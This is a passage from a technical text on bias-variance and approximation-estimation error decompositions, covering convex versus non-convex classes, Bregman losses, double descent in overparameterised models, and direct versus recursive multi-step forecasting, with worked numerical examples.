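In a non-convex class, two rules can have almost the same risk but make very different forecasts. It is then hard to tell from a finite sample which rule is better, and this slows learning.

Move the truth in the two-constant example from 0 to a small positive number δ. The best constant is now +1, with an excess risk of (1 − δ)², while −1 has an excess risk of (1 + δ)². Choosing wrongly costs the difference, 4δ. With normal noise of variance σ², the sample average is negative with probability Φ(−δ√n/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The expected estimation error is

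4δ · Φ(−δ√n/σ)

If δ is very small, a mistake is likely but adds little error, and if δ is large, a mistake adds a lot of error but is rare. The estimation error is largest when δ ≈ 0.75σ/√n, where it is about 0.68σ/√n.

In the convex class of all constants from −1 to 1, the best fit is the sample average, cut off at the ends of the interval. Its estimation error is at most σ²/n for any truth within the interval. With σ = 1, guaranteeing an estimation error of at most 0.01 takes 100 observations for the interval and about 4,600 for the two constants. Guaranteeing 0.001 takes 1,000 and about 460,000. Although the interval is the richer class and has no approximation error here, its worst-case estimation error is lower than that of the two constants once n exceeds about 2σ².

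Lee, Bartlett and Williamson (1998), in *The importance of convexity in learning with squared loss*, compare convex and non-convex classes in general. If a class is convex and of limited richness, a sample of order 1/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, is enough to come within ε of the best risk in the class, whatever the truth. If the class is not convex even after adding its limit points, any method that must return a member of the class needs a sample of order 1/ε². They recommend learning the convex hull instead, meaning all weighted averages of members and the limits of those averages. The hull approximates m at least as well and requires little extra data. For the constants +1 and −1, the hull is the interval from −1 to 1.

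*Agnostic Learning Nonconvex Function Classes* (Mendelson and Williamson, 2002) identified a gap in the proof of the lower bound. In a 2008 correction, Lee, Bartlett and Williamson acknowledged the error and restricted the result to cases that include every class of finite dimension. The corrected result still covers the two constants and all the examples in the original paper, including networks with a fixed number of step-shaped hidden units.

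Lecué and Mendelson (2010), in *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm*, trace the slow rate to ties, as in the two-constant example. If two or more functions in a class tie for best on some target, then for every large enough n there is a slightly different target for which the best fit to the sample has an estimation error of at least a constant times 1/√n, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. The constant increases with the variety of the tied functions. They prove this for noiseless outcomes, where samples differ only in their inputs.

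These are worst cases, and the worst target changes with the sample size. For a fixed δ of 0.1 and σ = 1, the two constants have an estimation error of 0.063 with 100 observations but 0.0003 with 1,000, which is below the interval's bound of 0.001. Their approximation error is 0.81, however, so forecasts from the interval are far better at either sample size. Mendelson and Williamson show that the faster rate holds for most targets even when the class is not convex, depending on how far the target lies from one with more than one best fit in the class.

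### Other loss functions

The split into noise, bias and variance requires a loss of a particular form, whereas the split into approximation and estimation error holds for any loss.

Heskes calls the decomposition "clean" if the noise does not depend on the forecasts, the variance does not depend on the outcomes, and the bias is simply the loss between a central outcome and a central forecast. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof of a known result, that every Bregman divergence has such a decomposition. These are losses of the form

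D(y, f) = F(y) − F(f) − F′(f)(y − f)

where F is a strictly convex function and F′ is its slope. If F(y) = y², this is squared error. The only term that involves both the outcome and the forecast is the product F′(f)·y. Averaging over outcomes therefore replaces y by its mean, and averaging over fitted models replaces F′(f) by its mean. The best forecast is still m, but the central forecast is the value whose slope F′ equals the average slope of the fitted models, which is not always their ordinary average.

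For probability forecasts under logarithmic loss, F′ is the log-odds. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and two equally common fitted models forecast 0.5 and 0.9. Their ordinary average is 0.7, but averaging their log-odds gives a central forecast of 0.75. The expected excess loss of 0.118 consists of a bias of 0.006 and a variance of 0.112. Whether a procedure is biased therefore depends on the loss as well as on its forecasts. Brown and Ali's theorem holds for all Bregman divergences, provided f̄ is the central forecast. In logistic regression the log-odds are linear in the predictors, so the central forecast is also a logistic regression, and the estimation bias under logarithmic loss cannot be negative.

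Brown and Ali left open which other losses have a clean decomposition. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proved that a loss that is continuous, never negative, and zero only when the forecast equals the outcome has one only if it is a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible transformation of both outcome and forecast. The squared difference between logarithms qualifies, for example. Any symmetric loss that qualifies is a squared distance after some such transformation.

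Absolute error does not decompose cleanly into bias and variance. Suppose the fitted models forecast 0 and 2 equally often. For any outcome between 0 and 2, the expected absolute error is 1. A clean decomposition would express this error as the distance from the outcome to a fixed central forecast, plus a variance that does not depend on the outcome. No central forecast makes this possible, because the distance changes with the outcome while the expected error stays at 1.

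The quantile loss fails in the same way. It equals τ per unit when the forecast is too low and 1 − τ per unit when it is too high, so the τ-quantile is the best forecast. With the same two forecasts, the expected loss changes by τ − 1/2 per unit as the outcome rises from 0 to 2. The loss relative to any single central forecast changes by either τ or τ − 1 per unit, so the two rates can't match.

For the 0/1 loss, which counts misclassified cases, variance can even reduce the expected loss. Suppose that 70% of fitted models put a case in class A and 30% put it in class B. The central forecast is A, and the variance is 0.3, the share of models that deviate from it. If A is correct, the expected loss is 0.3, all from variance. If B is correct, the central forecast has a loss of 1, and the deviations reduce the expected loss to 0.7. Pedro Domingos proposed a formula in 2000 that multiplies the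 variance by +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. As *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) points out, bias and variance can then no longer be averaged separately over a dataset. If the two cases are equally common, the average bias is 0.5 and the average variance is 0.3, but the average loss is 0.5, not the sum of 0.8.

For these losses an analyst can still compare risks. Brown and Ali adapt a proposal by the statistician Gareth James. He measures the effect of bias by R(f̄) − R(f*), where f* is the best possible forecast under the loss, and the effect of variance by E[R(f̂)] − R(f̄). In this form their theorem holds for any loss with a central forecast. But the effect of variance then depends on the outcomes and can be negative, as it is when B is correct.

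The lack of a clean decomposition for absolute error matters because forecasters often choose that loss to limit the influence of extreme outcomes. Heskes notes that Bregman divergences are sensitive to outliers and that clean decompositions do not extend to more robust losses. Deep ensembles raise a different problem because their networks forecast both a mean and a variance for each outcome. Under the usual Gaussian likelihood, the expected loss for a given outcome still divides into bias and variance, but Heskes sees no easy way to separate the noise from the bias.

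The bias-variance decomposition works better for forecasts of a whole distribution. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) extends it to proper scores, which on average reward a forecaster for reporting the true distribution, and the extension holds even when the forecast distribution has no parametric form. One common score takes the forecast probability that the outcome will fall below each possible threshold and adds up the squared errors. It therefore has the same clean decomposition as squared error. It also equals twice the average quantile loss over all values of τ, although no single quantile loss decomposes this way.

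The loss also determines how much averaging helps. Suppose that outcomes are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under squared error, averaging the constant forecasts −1 and +1 to get 0 halves the risk from 2 to 1. Under absolute error, all three forecasts have a risk of 1, so averaging doesn't help. If +1 is slightly more likely, the risk under absolute error falls linearly as the forecast moves from −1 to +1, and the forecaster again has to determine which constant is better. *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* gives general rates for matching the best of N given rules. The extra risk is of order (log N)/n under squared error but √((log N)/n) under absolute error and classification error. For the two constants, averaging avoids the slow rate under squared error but not under absolute error.

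## Models with more parameters than observations

The estimation error of least squares with Gaussian predictors, σ²p/(n − p − 1), grows without limit as the number of coefficients p approaches the number of observations n. However, many neural networks with far more parameters than observations fit their training data exactly and still forecast well, and their variance often falls as they get larger.

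### Why variance need not rise with model size

The identities derived earlier split each model's expected risk separately and do not link one model's variance to another's. They therefore do not imply the pattern textbooks usually teach, in which bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more flexible, so that risk follows a U-shaped curve. A fall in bias would force a rise in variance only if total risk stayed the same, but models are compared to find one with lower risk.

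The textbook pattern is therefore an empirical claim, and it holds for many methods. Neal lists evidence from nearest neighbours, kernel regression, splines, decision trees and polynomials. For neural networks, the support came largely from upper bounds such as Barron's, in which the limit on estimation error rises with the number of hidden units. A rising limit does not show that the error itself rises. Zhao notes that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit the training data exactly (interpolate).

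### Minimum-norm least squares

When a regression has more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients usually fit the training data exactly. Minimum-norm least squares chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Suppose there is one observation, with predictor values 1 and 2 and an outcome of 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it, and their sums of squares are 25, 10 and 5. The minimum-norm solution is (1, 2).

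Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) point out in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that ridge regression and gradient descent both lead to this solution. Ridge regression approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent reaches it if the coefficients start at zero and the steps are small enough, because every step is a linear combination of the training inputs. In the example, each step changes the coefficients in the ratio 1 to 2, so they end at (1, 2).

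Extra predictors can make the minimum-norm fit less sensitive to noise. With one training case that has outcome y and p predictors, each +1 or −1 at random, the minimum-norm solution gives every coefficient the size |y|/p. On a new case, the p contributions largely cancel, and the forecast has variance y²/p. As p grows, an error in the training outcome therefore affects the forecast less, but the forecast also captures less of the signal.

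### The peak at p = n

Hastie and colleagues calculate how these effects combine in large samples. Suppose that m is a linear function of p independent predictors, each with mean zero and variance 1, and that the squared coefficients add up to r². If n and p grow while γ = p/n stays fixed, the excess risk approaches

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1

The expression for γ below 1 is the earlier least-squares formula with numerator and denominator divided by n. When γ is above 1, the fitted coefficients are combinations of the n training inputs, which span only n of the p dimensions. With Gaussian predictors these dimensions are random, so on average they capture a share n/p of r² and miss the rest. Exchanging n and p in the earlier chi-squared argument gives the noise term, σ²n/(p − n − 1).

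The table uses r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. A forecast of zero for every case has an excess risk of 1.

| p/n | Missed signal | Effect of noise | Minimum-norm total | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | no limit | 0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
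| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Near p = n, some combination of predictors barely varies in the sample. Least squares divides by that small variation, which magnifies the noise. As p increases beyond n, the minimum-norm solution can have smaller coefficients, and the risk falls again. Between p/n = 0.8 and p/n = 1.33, the fitted model's forecasts are worse than always forecasting zero.

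The same formulas show that more data can make forecasts from an unpenalised model worse near p = n. With 100 predictors, the excess risk is 0.75 with 50 observations, 2.35 with 90 and 0.25 with 200. The function class contains m throughout, so all of the excess risk is estimation error, which usually falls with more data.

### How a ridge penalty removes the peak

The last column of the table comes from a formula in *What Causes the Test Error?* (Lin and Dobriban, 2020). With the best penalty, the excess risk at p = n is 0.39 and there is no peak. In the notation of the earlier ridge example, the best penalty is λ = pσ²/r², which is 25 for 100 predictors. This is the earlier rule λ = σ²/β² with β² replaced by the average squared coefficient, r²/p.

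The peak therefore results from too little regularisation and not from the number of parameters alone. The 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues implies that early stopping can also prevent it.

### When the best model lies beyond the peak

In the table, risk is lowest when p/n is smallest, because every model includes all the relevant predictors. In practice, a larger model usually includes relevant predictors that a smaller one omits. Risk can then fall, rise to a peak and fall again as the model grows, which is the full pattern of double descent.

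In Hastie and colleagues' model, the omitted share of the signal shrinks as (1 + γ)^(−a), where γ = p/n. With a = 1, a model with p = n omits half of the signal, and a model with p = 6n omits a seventh. The omitted signal is approximation error, and it also acts as extra noise during fitting. With r² and σ² as before, minimum-norm least squares never beats a forecast of zero when p is below n. Its excess risk is lowest near p = 6n, at 0.94.

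With the best ridge penalty, excess risk is lowest at about p = 1.4n, where it is 0.84, compared with 0.91 at p = 6n. A well-penalised model therefore performs best near the size at which an unpenalised model performs worst. Both models forecast poorly in absolute terms, but an analyst who tested only unpenalised models would greatly overestimate the model size needed.

Large models do better when the predictors are noisy measurements of a few hidden factors. Each new predictor adds information about the same factors, and the measurement errors average out. In an example with 20 factors, Hastie and colleagues find that the risk of minimum-norm least squares keeps falling as p grows beyond n. With enough predictors, the best penalty shrinks to zero.

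These linear results apply only partly to neural networks. If training barely changes a network's weights, its forecast is approximately linear in those changes, and each weight acts as a predictor. Hastie and colleagues warn that networks that learn new features during training may behave differently. Zhao similarly argues in a 2026 monograph that a theorem for networks whose weights barely change may explain why training converges without explaining how the network learns features.

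### Measurements on neural networks

Geman and colleagues claimed in 1992 that a network's bias falls and its variance rises with the number of hidden units. Neal re-examined their graphs and found that the graphs do not support this claim. In their experiment on handwritten digits, variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of network sizes. In a noise-free classification task based on a sine curve, variance is already falling between 7 and 15 hidden units. Geman and colleagues had noticed the decrease in the digit experiment and attributed it to incomplete convergence and perhaps to stopping training early.

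Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with modern training methods. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 50 random resamples of each dataset. They used no penalty and in most cases kept training long after the training error reached zero. Bias and variance both fell as the networks widened, on three standard image datasets and on two small tasks with 100 and 80 training cases. In the 80-case task, a noisy sine curve, the fitted functions became visibly more alike as the width rose from 15 to 10,000 units.

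The result for 100 cases depended on tuning the training step size separately for each width. When all widths used the same step size, bias no longer fell steadily. Variance also followed a different trend when the networks became deeper instead of wider.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that variance first rises and then falls as a network gets wider. They split 50,000 labelled photographs into two halves, trained a 34-layer network on each half, and repeated this for three random splits. They varied the width from one-eighth to four times the standard value. Bias fell throughout this range and was much larger than variance, so risk fell too. When they replaced some of the training labels with random ones, variance grew enough for risk to show double descent. Deeper networks had lower bias but slightly higher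 variance.

These experiments refuted the claim that variance must rise with network width, but they used fixed image datasets. They do not show how a wide network performs on a short economic series in which the relationships between variables change over time.

*The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) is a theoretical study of networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, both bias and variance grow without limit when the number of hidden units equals the number of observations. This peak appears even when the outcomes contain no noise. With the best penalty it disappears, and risk falls steadily as the network becomes wider. The result for bias differs from the steady fall found in other work from the same period because the studies define bias differently, which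 also affects how much of the error counts as variance.

### Optimisation error and random starting weights

A neural network's forecasts also depend on how it is trained. In a 2008 paper on large-scale learning, Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet added optimisation error to approximation and estimation error. This third error equals R(f̂) − R(ĝ), where ĝ is again the best fit to the sample. They focused on problems where computing time is scarcer than data. In such problems, a rough fit to many cases can forecast better than an exact fit to a few.

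When p exceeds n, more than one set of coefficients fits the sample best, and the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. In the example with predictor values 1 and 2, starting from coefficients (2, −1) leads to (3, 1) instead of (1, 2). This happens because training changes only the part of the starting coefficients that affects the training forecasts.

Starting weights are usually random, determined by a number called the seed. If the starting coefficients in the linear model are independent with mean zero, and their squares sum to v on average, they add v(1 − 1/γ) to the excess risk. With p = 2n and v = 1, the excess risk rises from 0.75 to 1.25, although the training error is still zero. The extra 0.5 is optimisation error if ĝ is the minimum-norm solution, but estimation error if any exact fit can serve as ĝ.

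The seed can also determine which functions the network is able to express. Yang and colleagues analyse a linear network that compresses d inputs into p random combinations and trains only the output weights. Suppose that it has unlimited data without noise, almost no penalty, and r² = 1. The network recovers the part of the signal that lies in its p random dimensions, so its excess risk is 1 − p/d. Averaging over seeds multiplies every true coefficient by p/d, so the squared bias is (1 − p/d)² and the variance is

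(p/d)(1 − p/d)

This variance rises until p = d/2 and then falls. At p = d/2, the excess risk of 0.5 is half squared bias and half variance. More data would not reduce the variance, because all of it comes from the seed. For any particular first layer, the whole 0.5 is approximation error.

### How the choice of averages changes the variance

With finite, noisy data, a forecast depends on the training inputs, the noise in the training labels (the recorded outcomes) and the random seed. Variance is measured around an average forecast, so its size depends on which of these sources the average is taken over.

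Lin and Dobriban study a linear network like the one above, with a random first layer whose combinations are uncorrelated. The table applies their formulas with p = n, p = 0.8d, r² = 1, a noise variance of 0.09 and a penalty of 0.01 in their scaling. The excess risk is 1.55 in every row.

| Average taken over | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Labels and inputs | 0.21 | 1.34 |
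| Labels, inputs and seeds | 0.08 | 1.47 |

Mei and Montanari average over label noise only, so the bias they report includes scatter from the inputs and the first layer. That scatter causes the peak in the bias. Yang and colleagues average over entire training sets, which moves the scatter from the inputs into the variance, so the two results are compatible. Hastie and colleagues also average over label noise only. In their linear model with p = 2n, the error of 0.5 from missed signal counts entirely as squared bias, but averaging over inputs as well moves half of it into the variance.

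It is also unclear how much of the variance to attribute to each source. Lin and Dobriban use analysis of variance, a standard method that separates the effect of each source alone from the effects of sources in combination. For the same network, it divides the variance of 1.47 as follows.

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Inputs alone | 0.14 |
| Seeds alone | 0.13 |
| Inputs and labels in combination | 0.17 |
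| Inputs and seeds in combination | 0.79 |
| All three in combination | 0.24 |

More than half of the variance comes from the interaction between inputs and seeds. One plausible reason is that a random first layer may produce a combination of inputs that barely varies in one sample but varies normally in another, so neither the sample nor the seed is responsible by itself. Lin and Dobriban say they do not fully understand why the effect is so large.

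The variance attributed to the seeds is 0.13 if an analyst first removes the effects of both labels and inputs, but 0.92 if the analyst first removes only the effects of labels. Neal and colleagues instead measure how much forecasts vary between seeds on the same training set, which would give 1.16 here. In their experiments, this variance fell as networks became wider, while the variance between training sets rose slowly and levelled off.

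A forecaster with one training set usually needs the figure of 1.16, because averaging over many seeds reduces the excess risk by exactly that amount, from 1.55 to 0.39. A single network with the best penalty has an excess risk of 0.56, so averaging works better here even with a penalty that is far too small. The average can use all d inputs, whereas a single network uses only p combinations of them.

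### Whether the peak depends on how complexity is counted

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) argues that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of complexity. It proposes an effective number of parameters, based on how a fitted model forms its forecasts on new inputs. When risk is plotted against this number, the double-descent curves for several non-neural methods take more traditional shapes.

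In the linear formulas, the effect of noise beyond the peak is σ²/(γ − 1), the same as for ordinary least squares with p/n = 1/γ. With 100 observations, a minimum-norm fit with 200 predictors is therefore as sensitive to noise as least squares with 50, and one with 1,000 predictors is as sensitive as least squares with 10. Complexity measured by sensitivity to noise is greatest at p = n and falls as more predictors are added.

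This restores the link between complexity and variance, though partly by definition. Risk still depends on more than complexity. In the earlier table, least squares with 50 predictors has an excess risk of 0.25, while the minimum-norm fit with 200 has 0.75 because it misses half the signal. The practical problem also remains, since an analyst chooses the number of parameters and an unpenalised model still forecasts poorly near p = n.

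### Choosing the size of a model

The penalty often matters more than the model's size. In the example where larger models omit less of the signal, the excess risk with the best penalty stays at about 0.84 from p = n to p = 2n. Without a penalty, it is unbounded at p = n and 1.25 at p = 2n. Analysts should therefore tune the penalty or stopping time separately for each size before comparing sizes. This matters especially in the dispute over return forecasts with thousands of parameters.

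If the models have no penalty, the comparison should include models with well over n parameters as well as models with fewer. An analyst who stops adding parameters when the validation error starts to rise will not see whether it falls again. A model of fixed size can also reach the peak in error as its training window grows. With 120 predictors and monthly data, the error of an unpenalised regression peaks after ten years, when the number of observations equals the number of predictors. Its forecasts may get worse as that date approaches even if the underlying relationship is stable.

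For neural networks, the comparison should also use several random seeds at each size, since a difference between two single networks may be due to their starting weights. If the final forecast will be an average over seeds, the analyst should compare averages at each size, because a narrow network may do much worse than a wide one when each is used alone but nearly as well when each is averaged over seeds.

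## Forecasting several steps ahead with nonlinear models

A forecaster with monthly data can predict inflation a year ahead in two ways. Recursive forecasting, which economists also call iterated forecasting, fits a model for one month ahead and applies it 12 times, using each forecast as an input to the next. Direct forecasting fits a separate model for each horizon, for example by regressing inflation 12 months later on today's data.

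The usual claim is that recursive forecasts have more bias and direct forecasts more variance. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) gives the standard reason, which is that the recursive method estimates its parameters more precisely but is prone to bias if the one-step model is wrong.

A linear example shows the effect on variance. Suppose y(t+1) = b·y(t) + ε, where ε has variance σ², and an analyst fits models of this form to n observations. The recursive forecast h steps ahead multiplies y(t) by b̂^h. To first order, an error in b̂ changes b̂^h by h·b^(h−1) times as much, so the estimation error is h²b^(2h−2)σ²/n. The direct model estimates the h-step coefficient from observations whose noise has a larger variance and overlaps between neighbouring observations. Bartlett's formula for the variance of a sample autocorrelation gives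 its estimation error. The table gives both estimation errors for b = 0.8, in multiples of σ²/n.

| Steps ahead | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 4.19 | 6.80 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 11.87 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 12.64 |

At long horizons the true coefficient is close to zero. The recursive method estimates it as a high power of b̂, which is also close to zero, while the direct method estimates it from noisy data. The recursive method's advantage depends on the one-step model being correct and linear.

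### How noise becomes systematic error

Now let y(t+1) = g(y(t)) + ε, where g may be curved. The best forecast two steps ahead is the conditional mean

E[g(g(y) + ε)]

Simple recursion gives g(g(y)) instead, because it replaces the unknown shock by its average of zero. The two are equal for every y if g is linear, but generally not otherwise. For g(y) = 0.5y²,

E[0.5(g(y) + ε)²] = 0.5g(y)² + 0.5σ²

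so recursion misses by 0.5σ² even though it uses the true function.

Suppose that ε is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability and that y is now 1. The one-step mean is 0.5, and the next value is either 1 or 0. Applying g to these two values gives 0.5 and 0, so the two-step mean is 0.25. Recursion instead applies g to the one-step mean and forecasts 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125. The squared difference is 0.016, or 5% of the two-step noise variance from this starting point. The relative error in the forecast grows quickly at later steps.

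| Steps ahead | Recursion with the true g | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.160 |

Recursive forecasts converge to zero, but from the second step on the conditional mean is at least 0.125, because each new shock increases the average squared value.

Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, derive the general two-step approximation. The two-step conditional mean exceeds the recursive forecast g(g(y)) by about ½σ²g″, where g″ is the second derivative of g at the one-step forecast. The recursive forecast is therefore too low where g curves upwards and too high where it curves downwards. This offset remains even when the one-step model is perfect, so more data do not remove it. A direct model avoids the offset by estimating the two-step mean directly,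 but that mean can be a more complicated function. In the example it is 0.125y⁴ + 0.125, so the direct method needs a fourth-degree polynomial, while the one-step model needs only a quadratic.

Ben Taieb and Atiya also conclude that variance in the one-step fit tends to make the two-step bias worse, but their formula implies the opposite in the simplest case. If the one-step fit is right on average and has variance η², that bias is about ½(η² − σ²)g″. It shrinks as η² rises from zero to σ², because scatter in the first forecast partly makes up for the missing shock.

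### Averaging over simulated shocks

The remedy is to put the shocks back. The forecaster

1. calculates the one-step forecast and adds a randomly drawn shock;
2. applies the model to the result, and continues in this way up to the required horizon;
3. repeats the process several thousand times and averages the final values.

In the example, about half of the simulated paths pass through 1 and half through 0, and their average approaches 0.25.

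Kock and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models*, recommend drawing the shocks from their distribution if it is known and from the model's past residuals otherwise. For longer horizons, they suggest drawing consecutive residuals together in case the shocks are not independent. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) extends this approach to models without a fixed functional form and to shocks whose variance depends on the current state. To minimize absolute error, it uses the median of the simulated outcomes instead of their mean.

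The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the noise. Misfit left in the residuals makes the simulated shocks too large, and overfitting makes them too small by shrinking the residuals.

Forecasters often use shortcuts instead. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) includes several models of the logarithm of volatility, whose forecasts have to be converted back to volatility. If the noise in the logarithm is normal with variance s², converting a one-step forecast requires adding s²/2 to the predicted logarithm. One model in the study makes this correction at every step and feeds the corrected forecast back in. Another corrects only the final forecast, using the one-step variance. Neither shortcut is exact in general. For a log model with one lag and a coefficient of 0.8, the right correction to a two-step forecast is 1.64 times s²/2. The first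 shortcut would give 1.8 times s²/2, and the second would give s²/2.

### When the one-step model is wrong

Recursion can also be biased without any curvature. Suppose that

y(t+1) = 0.3y(t) + 0.5y(t−1) + ε

and that the series has a variance of 1. An analyst uses only the latest value. Its correlation with the next value is 0.6 and with the one after that 0.68. The best one-step coefficient is therefore 0.6, and recursion gives a two-step coefficient of 0.6² = 0.36. The direct method gives 0.68. With unlimited data, the expected squared error two steps ahead is 0.64 for recursion and 0.54 for the direct method.

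The recursive class contains the best direct rule, since a one-step coefficient of 0.825 would produce a two-step coefficient of 0.68. However, training on one-step errors selects a different member of the class. One solution is to keep the recursive form but choose its parameters to minimise the error at the required horizon. In Ben Taieb and Atiya's simulations, this performed better than ordinary recursion at long horizons, mainly by reducing variance.

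### What iteration does to the function class

Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, ask whether recursive models are inherently more biased. They divide the expected error at horizon h into three terms:

noise + E[(m − f_H)²] + E[(f_H − f̂)²]

where m is now the h-step conditional mean and H is either the class of direct models or the class of iterated one-step models. The second term is the approximation error. The third, which they call estimation variance, is the mean squared distance from the best-in-class function, and the sum omits the cross term between the two, which need not vanish for an iterated class.

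They state that the two classes have the same approximation error when the predictors are linear. Their proof covers two lags and two steps. Iterating

ŷ(t+1) = b1·y(t) + b2·y(t−1)

gives two-step coefficients of b1² + b2 and b1b2. To reach any desired pair α1 and α2, set b2 = α1 − b1² and solve

b1³ − α1b1 + α2 = 0

A cubic equation always has a real solution, so every direct two-lag model is also an iterated one.

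The result does not hold for all linear models. With one lag, the iterated model's two-step coefficient is b², which can't be negative. Suppose that y(t+1) = −0.5y(t−1) + ε. A direct one-lag model can learn the correct two-step coefficient of −0.5, but the closest an iterated one can get is zero, which gives it an approximation error equal to a quarter of the variance of the series. More generally, matching the p two-step coefficients of a direct model requires solving an equation of degree p + 1 in b1. This equation always has a real solution if p is even, but if p is odd, iterated models can't match some direct models.

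For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues use the example

ŷ(t+1) = b1·y(t) + b2·y(t−1) + b3·y(t)y(t−1)

Substituting the forecast back into the model gives these two-step coefficients:

| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| y(t) | b1² + b2 |
| y(t−1) | b1b2 |
| y(t)y(t−1) | b3(b1 + b2) |
| y(t)² | b1b3 |
| y(t)²y(t−1) | b3² |

The paper prints the first two coefficients as b1 + b2² and 2b1b2. These can't be right, because they don't reduce to the linear case when b3 is zero. With b1 = 0.5 and b2 = 0.2, the correct values are 0.45 and 0.10, but the printed formulas give 0.54 and 0.20. The description of the simulation repeats the mistake, so the simulation's results may be affected.

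The iterated model has two terms that a direct model of the same form lacks, but still only three free parameters. If b3 is nonzero, the coefficient on y(t)²y(t−1) is too, so the two classes share only linear functions. Which class has the lower approximation error depends on the series. If the one-step model is true, iteration gives the exact two-step mean because the second step is linear in y(t+1). Noise first causes an error at the third step, where the product y(t+2)y(t+1) contains the same shock twice. The iterated forecast then differs from the true mean by b3(b1 + b3·y(t))σ².

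### How estimation error passes through the iterations

Green and colleagues next study how errors in the one-step parameters affect the h-step forecast. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the estimated one-step parameters, and J the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the h-step coefficients with respect to them. To first order, the h-step coefficients have covariance JΣJᵀ. Weighting this by the average products of the predictors gives the estimation variance of the recursive forecast:

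EV(h) ≈ tr(JΣJᵀQ̃) = T_h · EV(1)

Here Q̃ contains the average products of the terms in the h-step model, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and T_h is the amplification factor. In the one-lag linear model, J is h·b^(h−1), so the recursive column of the first table gives T_h. It exceeds 1 at moderate horizons and falls below 1 at longer ones.

They tested the formula on simulated two-lag linear series, with 10,000 training observations and 50 trials for each setting. The formula matched the measured variance almost perfectly when the series was recorded without error, but less well as measurement error grew. Measurement error also favoured the direct method. A likely reason is that a series recorded with error depends on more than its last two values, so the two-lag model is wrong and the best one-step fit is no longer the best two-step fit.

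Formulas for irreducible noise can overstate it if they apply the coefficients of the underlying series to the noisy records. Consider a one-lag example where the underlying series and the measurement error each have a variance of 1 and the true coefficient is 0.8. Using 0.8 to forecast the next record from the current one gives an expected squared error of 2.0, while using 0.4 gives 1.68.

The final experiment used ETTm1, a standard dataset of electricity-transformer measurements. Green and colleagues trained recursive and direct networks, each with only two hidden units, to forecast two steps ahead from 50 lags, using 50 random seeds at each sample size. The recursive network had a lower average error on both training and test data, but its test error varied more between seeds at every sample size. Green and colleagues interpret this as lower bias and higher estimation variance.

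The experiment supports the first interpretation better than the second. With so few hidden units, applying the network twice probably makes it more expressive than applying it once. But the recursive network was trained on the two-step error, so it avoided the usual disadvantage of one-step training. The spread of test errors also differs from the variance of the forecasts. For example, in the earlier class containing only the constants +1 and −1, with m = 0, every fitted model has the same risk, yet the forecasts have a variance of 1.

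### Simulations with a known conditional mean

Ben Taieb and Atiya measured bias and variance directly, which requires knowing the conditional mean, so they simulated three processes: one that moves smoothly between two regimes, a neural network with two hidden units fitted to sunspot numbers, and a linear model with six lags. For each process they generated 2,000 training series of 50, 100 or 400 observations and tested the forecasts on 2,000 cases, at horizons that reached at least ten steps. To find the conditional mean, they simulated 30,000 continuations of each test case. They forecast with nearest neighbours and neural networks, choosing the lags and complexity by cross-validation.

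The results contradict the usual claim about variance. Recursive forecasts generally had the highest variance, which increased markedly with the horizon for most processes. Their bias was sometimes the highest and sometimes the lowest. Direct forecasts improved relative to the others as the series became longer, and with 400 observations they generally had the lowest bias. Recursion did relatively well on short series, where the direct method loses h − 1 training cases at horizon h. It also did well when a neural network forecast the network process or the linear process, because the model class then contained the true one-step function.

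These recursive forecasts did not include simulated shocks, so some of their bias was avoidable.

Joint forecasting, a third method, trains one model to predict all horizons at once. It generally had a lower variance because the horizons share parameters. With 50 observations, two lags and two hidden units, a direct network for ten steps ahead has 39 training errors for 9 parameters. A joint network has 390 training errors for 36 parameters, although errors from the same starting point overlap and carry less information than independent ones. Joint models had a large bias at short horizons because the larger errors at long horizons dominate training. Ben Taieb and Atiya recommend a compromise that trains the model for each horizon on the neighbouring horizons as well.

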